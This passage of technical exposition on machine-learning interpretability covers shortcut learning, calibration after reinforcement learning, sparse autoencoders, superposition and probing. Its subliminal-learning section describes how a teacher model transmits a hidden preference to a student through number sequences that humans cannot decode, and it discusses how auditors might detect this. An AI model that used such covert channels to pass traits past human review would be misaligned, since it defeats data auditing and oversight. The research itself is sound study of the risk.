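Researchers have other ways to separate a disease from its proxies. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds signs of one disease to a healthy X-ray, so that researchers can see whether the scores for other diseases change. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers covered parts of medical images and found strong evidence that networks could use regions of chest X-rays irrelevant to the disease. For glaucoma, the performance figures showed no sign of a shortcut, but passing one such test does not rule out a shortcut.

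### Scanners of the same model

Even scanners of the same model can leave differences in their images that a neural network can detect. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied images of 153 people with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs, and 142 healthy people. The images came from two scanners of the same model, which send laser pulses into tissue and record the resulting sound. After Bender and colleagues corrected the visible differences between the scanners, such as streaks from broken sensors, a network could still identify the scanner with an AUC of 1.0, whereas the AUC for identifying the disease was only about 0.77.

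They then varied how closely the scanner was linked to the disease. They measured this link with the phi coefficient φ, which is 0 if both scanners have the same proportion of patients, and 1 or −1 if one scanner has all the patients and the other has all the healthy people. If there are as many patients as healthy people, a φ of 0.5 means one scanner has 75% of the patients and 25% of the healthy people.

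Networks trained without a link did about equally well on every test set. Networks trained with a link of strength 0.5 did well if the test set had the same link or a stronger one, and got steadily worse as the link weakened or reversed. The bias was already noticeable at a strength of 0.25. With a perfect link, the predictions depended on the scanner alone.

The two machines were different versions of the same scanner model, so the effect might be smaller between identical ones. The method is still useful, because a single test set with the same link as the training set would have hidden the problem. Balancing the training data made the output fair across both scanners, although the network's early layers still carried information about which scanner had made the image.

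### When a score of 0.7 is a probability

A score can track the right thing and still be wrong as a probability. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. To read 0.7 as a 70% chance, we need calibration, which means that among all cases with a score of p, a share p turn out to be positive:

P(positive, given a score of p) = p

For a model that answers questions, "positive" means that the answer is correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

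ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |share correct − average score|

Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09. In this table, a score of 0.7 means a 60% chance.

Calibration also depends on where the cases come from. On a plot of actual frequency against predicted probability, a calibrated score follows a line with a slope of 1. Zech and colleagues found a slope of 0.047 when they applied the network trained at Mount Sinai to NIH images, and 10.4 when they applied the NIH network to Mount Sinai images. Differences in pneumonia rates and labelling between the hospitals left each network badly miscalibrated at the other.

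Language models also differ in how closely their probabilities match their accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical exam questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Training after pretraining can damage calibration. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as early evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback can damage calibration by concentrating the probability on too few answers. In the 2025 paper's own comparison of two versions of Llama 2, the base model was well calibrated, and the chat version's answers depended more on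 how a question was worded.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one trained further on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked the newer Qwen3-8B during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems. The model's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but it was now overconfident even in its wrong answers.

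### Forecasts and favoured answers

The reason is that the two kinds of training reward different numbers. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain this with a biased coin. Suppose it lands on heads 70% of the time, the training texts report every toss, and a model gives "heads" the probability q. Pretraining minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the word that actually follows:

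loss = −0.7 · ln q − 0.3 · ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. It is lowest at exactly q = 0.7, so pretraining pushes the output towards the true frequency.

Now suppose reinforcement learning gives the model one point for each correct guess. The average reward is

reward = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model is trained by rewarding each correct guess. If the model guesses heads with probability q, its chance of being correct is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This is 0.58 at q = 0.7 and rises to 0.7 at q = 1, so the best strategy is to guess heads every time. After such training, a high probability for "heads" shows that training favoured this answer over the alternatives, and is no longer a forecast of how often heads will come up.

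In practice the output ends up somewhere in between, because, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains, engineers also keep the trained model close to the base model. If they subtract a penalty with weight β for moving away from the base model's probabilities, the best new probability of an answer y is proportional to

(base probability of y) × e^(average reward of y / β)

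With base probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, "heads" has a probability of 0.78 if β is 1 and 0.99 if β is 0.1. Someone who sees only the 0.99 cannot tell how much of it comes from the coin and how much from the engineers' choice of β.

Even a pretrained model predicts what people write, which is not always what is true. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely bother to write that a banana is yellow. The wording of the prompt also affects what the probabilities should be. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often "are" follows those words in text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the best answer is always the most common word, so its probability should be close to 1.

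Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers who call this overconfidence a calibration failure have made a category error. I think they are right about the cause. For anyone who still needs a probability, they recommend asking the model to state one in its answer, though they admit that models often do this badly. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), the confidence stated by GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.329 on one dataset. Fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into actual frequencies lowered the ECE to 0.031.

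However, a score can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. A forecaster who gives every case the average rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two cases apart. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), shows this weakness. GPT-5-mini's corrected confidence had a Brier score of 0.235, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

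Engineers can also reward calibration directly. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a reward that combines correctness with a proper scoring rule, under which stating the true probability gives the best average result. One such rule is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.3. There is more reason to read a stated 0.7 as a probability when the model was trained this way, but researchers should still check it on the kind of cases they care about.

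### Number sequences that carry a preference

An output can also carry information unrelated to its label. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. One model, the teacher, gets an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues sequences of random numbers. In a typical example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the prompt gives 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher adds numbers such as 654, 823 and 571. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences without the owl instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

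The effect varies widely with the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that loved cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change every weight freely, and 87% of the time with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each table of weights to a simple pattern. Unrestricted training also passed on the preference strongly when they used 500,000 different sequences. This contradicts the conclusion of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) that the effect depends on LoRA.

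Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context. In one experiment, a student named the wolf 50% of the time when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training examples, and 13% of the time without it.

Controls show that the effect depends on which model produced the training output. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on these answers improved its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6%. With a different choice of trainable weights, the letter-counting teacher's student reached 59.8%.

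The most informative control uses a student built on a different model. Dubiński and colleagues note that in the original study, the preference for owls passed between copies of the same model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A network with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the number output is w₁ + w₂, the owl output is w₂, and both weights start at 0. The teacher's training raises w₂ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to match only the teacher's number output. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the student's owl output rises to 0.5 even though no example mentioned owls. In a different network whose number output is w₁ − w₂, matching the teacher's number output of 1 would change the weights to 0.5 and −0.5, and the owl output would fall to −0.5.

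The effect of changing one weight in a large network depends on all the others, so copies that start with the same weights respond to changes in the same way. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proves the general case. If the teacher and student start from the same weights and each take a single small training step, matching the teacher's unrelated outputs cannot push the student away from the teacher's task. With longer training, this guarantee no longer holds exactly.

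"Subliminal Learning" also includes an experiment with handwritten digits. The teacher learns to classify digits and has some extra outputs that the training loss does not include. The student learns only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it then classifies real digits much better than chance. In the experiments, this worked only when the student and teacher started with the same weights.

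Researchers disagree about what carries the preference in language models. One proposal is that certain number tokens are linked to animal tokens, so that making "owl" more probable also makes those numbers more probable. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference still transferred when other researchers trained only on tokens without such links. Those researchers traced the transfer instead to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

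Blank and colleagues found that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction and training shifts the student's activations in a similar one. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. But a single direction does not explain every case. In the letter-counting experiment, the best direction Dubiński and colleagues could find raised accuracy only to 48.8%.

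The number lists therefore contain information about owls, but whether it can be recovered depends on the model used to read them. Someone who has the teacher's original model could detect it by computing how probable the lists are with and without the instruction about owls, since on average they are more probable with it. A person reading the lists finds only numbers, and an unrelated model gets little or nothing about owls from them, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. In a related experiment, a teacher answered ordinary questions instead of continuing numbers, and its preference passed to other models more easily. Researchers later found subtle traces of the preference in the wording of those answers, and people could often detect these traces by reading the answers.

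Reading the data is not enough to tell what a model will learn from it. Feng and colleagues advise auditors to consider how engineers will use the data, because the same 25,800 sequences had almost no effect under one training method and a very strong effect under another.

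## Choosing which internal numbers to read together

Unlike a network's outputs, its internal numbers don't come with labels, and a researcher has to choose which ones to read together before she can ask what they mean. In the layer that produced Lucie's 13,483, the researcher could read each neuron on its own, or a direction, such as 0.8 times one neuron's value plus 0.6 times another's. She could also read a subspace, which combines several directions, much as a position on a map needs both latitude and longitude.

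### Single neurons and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether neurons are better units than arbitrary directions. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and found the test images that activated a given neuron most. They then drew a random direction v and found the images x with the highest value of φ(x) · v, where φ(x) is the layer's list of activations. The images found by each search shared a visible feature. For example, one neuron responded most to digits with a diagonal stroke, and one random direction to digits with a loop at the lower left. The same appeared to hold for photographs in the image classifier AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual neurons.

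However, they judged the images by eye and looked only at the few with the highest values. Ten images of the digit 2 will seem to have something in common whichever direction was used to select them.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this inspection with a count. They used images in which people had marked the areas showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as lamps or wheels. For each neuron, they marked the areas where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the areas for each concept:

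score = area in both / area in at least one

If a neuron marks 300 pixels, lamps cover 200, and 100 pixels are in both, the score is 100/400 = 0.25. A neuron counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues then rotated a layer of 256 neurons in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotation replaced each neuron with a blend of all 256 but lost no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly. Yet the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in the number of concepts detected in both networks it tested.

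This is better evidence than the rows of similar images, and it shows that training had aligned many concepts with single neurons. But a neuron can pass the 0.04 threshold even if almost 96% of the combined area lies outside the overlap, so the result does not show that each neuron has one meaning.

### Why some axes are special

The ReLU makes training more likely to align concepts with individual neurons. It acts on each neuron separately, so when a neuron carries only one concept, the ReLU can cut off weak, mistaken signals for that concept without affecting others. Researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its individual axes are special.

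Transformers, the usual design for language models, also contain activations with no such function. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. As with the final activation, an engineer could rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate without changing the outputs, so its coordinates should be no more meaningful than any other directions.

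In practice, some of them stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of these sometimes took extreme values. To measure the effect, they used kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / (average of (x − mean)²)²

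Numbers that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If features lay in random directions, every coordinate would mix many of them, and its values should follow such a curve. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out rounding errors and the step that rescales activations between layers as causes. They tentatively attributed the high kurtosis to Adam, a popular optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

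For each weight, Adam divides the usual gradient-descent step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. At the first step, this cancels the gradient's size and leaves only its sign for each weight. If the gradient is (3, 1), which points 18 degrees above the first axis, Adam moves along the line through (1, 1), at 45 degrees. If the axes were turned to put the first one along the gradient, the gradient would be (3.16, 0) and Adam would move along the same line as the gradient. The path of training therefore depends on the choice of axes.

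In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) confirmed the suspicion by training similar models with different optimisers. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related method RMSProp, and about 3 with gradient descent. A version of Adam that works in rotated coordinates removed the extreme values without making the model worse. The same coordinates were extreme for every input, so Kaul and colleagues suspect that they do not stand for anything, despite their large values.

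*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) found the same dependence in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Singh made two copies of a model that differed only by a rotation inside each head, so their outputs were identical. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the weights that determine which tokens the heads take information from differed by 56%. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats all rotations alike, so how special the axes are may depend on the training method. Adam seems to benefit from the usual axes, since *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) reports that it trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the weights.

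Recent work suggests that neurons in language models are more useful than researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many numbers inside Llama 3.1 8B are needed to reproduce its preference for "are" over "is" after "The parents". They kept a chosen set of activations and replaced the others with their averages. Earlier comparisons had used the block's outputs, where weights have already mixed the neurons together. Taking activations straight after the function that acts on each neuron, they needed about 100 times fewer than with those outputs. With a better method of ranking neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the preference almost fully. But a neuron that matters for verb agreement may also respond to unrelated things in other texts.

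### More features than dimensions

Many neurons do respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The linear representation hypothesis offers another unit. It holds that each feature, in the sense of a property of the input, has its own direction d, and that an activation h is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength a of its feature:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

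Such a code suits a neural network because neurons compute weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can read a direction in one step. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which only some concepts work this way, but clear counterexamples to a strong version, in which all do.

A layer can have more feature directions than neurons. Suppose two neurons in SmartCredit have to carry three features: low income, late payments and an interest in French film. Training could give them three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

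- low income: (1, 0)
- late payments: (−0.5, 0.87)
- French film: (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. For example, the second is positive for late payments and negative for French film. To read a feature, the next layer computes the dot product h · d, where d is that feature's direction. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and that of any two different directions is −0.5.

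| Features present | h | Readings for income, payments, film | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Low income and late payments | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU removes the false readings and the result is exact. With two, the right features show up, but each reading is half its true value. With all three, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

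Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others. The squared error is 0 for one feature, 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 for two and 3 for all three, so the average is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

If the network instead represented two features with one neuron each and left out the third, the average error would be p. When p is 0.05, sharing gives an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.05 for leaving a feature out. Sharing gives the larger error when p is 0.5, at 0.56 compared with 0.5.

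Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements. They trained networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and recover it:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and the network uses the same direction to write a feature and to read it back. With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement depended on how often the features were zero. When they were rarely zero, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

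Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1. For each feature in the triangle, the value is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three features together use both dimensions. Large layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

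The angles between such directions can be misleading, because features with opposite directions need not have opposite meanings. In these small networks, features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, and features that often occurred together tended to get directions at right angles.

These experiments used artificial data in which the researchers had chosen the features. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

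### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network, researchers know the activation h but not the directions or the strengths. Even if they knew the three directions, they could explain h = (0.5, 0.87) in many ways, because the directions add up to zero. Strengths of (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 2) all give the same h. A researcher who assumes that strengths are never negative and that few features are present at once would choose (1, 1, 0).

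A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes the same assumption and also learns the directions. It has two parts:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the dictionary, and each number in z is the strength of one of them. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as h has numbers. Training uses a large collection of activations and lowers the loss

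L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Engineers keep every dictionary direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving the strengths and doubling the lengths of the directions, without using fewer entries.

Suppose an SAE has found the triangle and receives h = (2, 0.2). With the three directions as encoder weights and no biases, it works as follows:

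1. Multiplying h by each direction gives 2, −0.83 and −1.17.
2. The ReLU turns these into z = (2, 0, 0).
3. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0).

The SAE represents the activation as "low income, strength 2", with a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. If λ is 0.2, the loss is 0.04 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.44.

For h = (0.5, 0.87), which contains two features, the same encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns an activation only half as long as h. Doubling the encoder weights would fix this case but give the wrong answer for the first. No encoder of this form handles every single feature and every pair correctly in this example. Searching for the best combination of features for each activation would avoid the problem, but it is too slow for the billions of tokens in a typical training set. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that the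 simple encoder may not be able to learn the solutions this search would find.

### Rules for choosing the active entries

The L1 penalty also makes the SAE understate the strength of features that are clearly present. In the example with h = (2, 0.2), the loss at strength z is (2 − z)² + 0.04 + 0.2z, which is lowest at z = 1.9 rather than 2. Researchers call this shrinkage, and newer SAEs avoid it by changing how they select entries. The table applies three selection rules to four entries for which the encoder has computed 2, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5.

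| Rule | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, trained with L1 | Everything above zero | 2, 0.6, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 1 | The k largest values | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds 0.5, 1, 0.2 and 0.5 | Values above each entry's own threshold | 2, 0, 0.3, 0 |

TopK is the easiest to set up, because engineers choose the number of active entries directly, usually between 32 and 150, instead of searching for a good λ. But it allows as many entries for a full stop as for a complicated phrase. The Batch TopK variant sets the total number of entries across many activations, so some can use more than others.

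JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry during training. According to Barez and colleagues, it gave the most accurate reconstructions in a comparison at equal sparsity, but it needs the most tuning. They also warn that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

None of the three rules in the table allows negative strengths. Nelson and colleagues note that dictionaries therefore often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, where one direction with both positive and negative strengths would be enough. They use a version of TopK that keeps the values furthest from zero, positive or negative.

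### Dictionary size

No dictionary size is right for every purpose. When engineers enlarge a dictionary, one entry often splits into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of an entry that responds to "bank" in any sense, which may split into one entry for investment banks and another for river banks. That split is an improvement, but splitting may also produce entries that only detect particular words. Some entries may never become active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), when a dictionary had twice as many entries as there were neurons, sometimes fewer than half the entries were active enough to interpret.

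A more deceptive problem is absorption, in which a specific entry activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0), and whatever else the model represents about the word "short" has the direction (0, 1). The activation for "short" is then (1, 1). Two separate entries reconstruct it with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single entry for "short", with the direction (0.71, 0.71), needs a strength of only 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the L1 penalty favours the single entry. TopK also favours it because it uses one active entry instead of two.

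The entry for "starts with S" then does not respond to "short", although it responds to most other S words. Someone who used it as a detector would miss cases, and the reconstruction error would not reveal them. Researchers can find such gaps by training a probe on the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds and the entry does not. Barez and colleagues suggest that a probe may be more reliable than an SAE if researchers know in advance which concept they want.

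Separately trained dictionaries can also differ, but *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that even the entries that don't reappear span similar subspaces each time.

### Features that need several dimensions

Some concepts do not fit on a line. If a model stored the days of the week as strengths from 1 to 7 along one direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. On a circle, they are neighbours. With Monday as day 0, day n has two coordinates:

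(cos(n × 360°/7), sin(n × 360°/7))

Each day is then about 51 degrees from the next, and "two days later" is a turn of 103 degrees from any starting day.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports such circles for days and months in several language models. At many layers, they appear in the two directions along which the activations vary most. Using 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months, the researchers report evidence that models use the circles for this arithmetic. GPT-2 also has the circles but fails at both tasks.

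A more general form of the linear hypothesis makes room for such features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) writes an activation as

h = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + S₃f₃ + …

where each fᵢ is a list of coordinates and the columns of Sᵢ are the directions that those coordinates use. For weekdays, f has two numbers and S has two columns. If every f has only one number, this is the ordinary hypothesis again. The need for two dimensions also survives a change of code. An invertible linear map can turn the circle into an ellipse, but it cannot flatten it into a line.

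*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved arrangements for age, temperature, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness along another dimension. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This shows that the positions affect the output, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the points between two days, because the output of such a network changes smoothly between almost any two activations.

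*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that weekdays form a continuous ring. In ordinary text, weekday activations seem to fill the gaps between the seven points. Activations in the gaps might represent something between two days, or the surrounding text might shift all seven days together. To separate these explanations, the researchers took texts that end in a weekday, replaced the last word with each of the seven days in turn, and subtracted the average of the seven activations. If the days are separate spokes in one plane, a reader still needs the whole plane to see their order, but has no reason to interpret the gaps.

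### What this means for methods that use one direction

A probe that reads one direction can succeed even if the feature is a circle, such as the days of the week arranged in order. A probe pointing at Tuesday reads 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for every other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Tuesday from the rest. The probe's success therefore does not show that "Tuesday" is an independent, one-dimensional feature.

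The mistake matters when a researcher tries to change the day, for example from Friday to Tuesday. Adding the Tuesday direction to the Friday activation produces a point halfway between the directions for Wednesday and Thursday, at only 0.45 of the normal distance from the centre. To get Tuesday, the researcher has to replace both coordinates.

A sparse autoencoder can also hide the circle. Four entries, pointing along the two axes and their opposites, can reconstruct all seven days, but most days need two of them. Tuesday needs strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, a total of about 1.4. If each day has its own entry, Tuesday needs only that entry, at a strength of 1. The sparsity rule therefore favours seven separate day detectors, and the circular arrangement of the days can then be found in the angles between the entries but not in their names.

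Bhalla and colleagues call this solution tiling. They found that real SAEs are often messier, with many redundant entries responding to overlapping parts of a curve. The SAE may still reconstruct the activations well, but someone who reads its entries one at a time may miss the concept or give an entry a false meaning. A curve can also be tiled in many ways, which may explain some of the differences between dictionaries from separate training runs.

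Researchers can instead search for groups of entries that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues looked both for entries that are active at the same time and for entries that are active together less often than chance would predict. The first criterion alone would miss the seven day detectors, because an activation for Monday is not also one for Tuesday. Their search recovered the shapes they had built into artificial data, and it found both known and new shapes in Llama. They consider such searches the best option currently available but unreliable, because many entries respond to a mixture of things and do not clearly belong to one group.

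## Naming a feature

After choosing which numbers to read together, a researcher still has to find out what they represent. She can start with a concept, such as "late payment", and look for activations that track it. Or she can start with a neuron or an entry in an SAE's dictionary and look for words that describe it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) points out that a search for known concepts cannot describe a whole dictionary, because it finds only the concepts somebody thought to look for.

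### Training a probe for a concept

To look for a concept, the researcher collects activations for inputs whose correct answers she knows, and trains a probe to predict those answers. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes

p = softmax(W h + b)

where h is the activation, W has one row of weights for each possible answer, and b has one constant for each. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", a single list of weights w is enough:

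probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Suppose two of SmartCredit's activations are (2, 1) for an applicant, and a probe for late payments has learned w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the probe gives late payments a probability of 0.73. The weights w also define a direction, which the researcher can propose as the network's representation of late payments.

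High probe accuracy is not enough to support this proposal, because the network may not use the information the probe finds. For example, a network with fair outputs still had traces of the scanner in its early layers.

The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes sorted words into 45 grammatical categories, such as singular noun, using ELMo's activations. They also gave probes a control task, in which each word has a random category that it keeps wherever it appears. ELMo cannot have learned these categories, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its category. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

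| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real grammar, and it could memorise almost anything. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

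Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which would help a probe guess their categories even if the layer didn't represent grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task is unlike real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task gives it the same category everywhere, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. The control therefore detects only one way a probe can succeed by itself.

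Researchers can design controls for other shortcuts too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will be useful when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

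### The board inside an Othello network

A probe can also fail because the researchers chose the wrong concept, as happened with the Othello network that Coelho Mollo and Millière use as their main example. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour.

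Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as A4, and the network learned to predict a legal next move without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network without any games that began with it. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

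They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, only a little better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, classified each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours") instead of as black or white. The table shows the share of squares that each probe got right at three of the network's layers, which are numbered from 0.

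| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| With a hidden layer, black or white | 63.4% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The network's code was linear after all. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white, but this is another exclusive-or problem, because a disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn. A linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, but a probe with a hidden layer can. At least some of the complexity that Li and colleagues attributed to the network was therefore in their probe.

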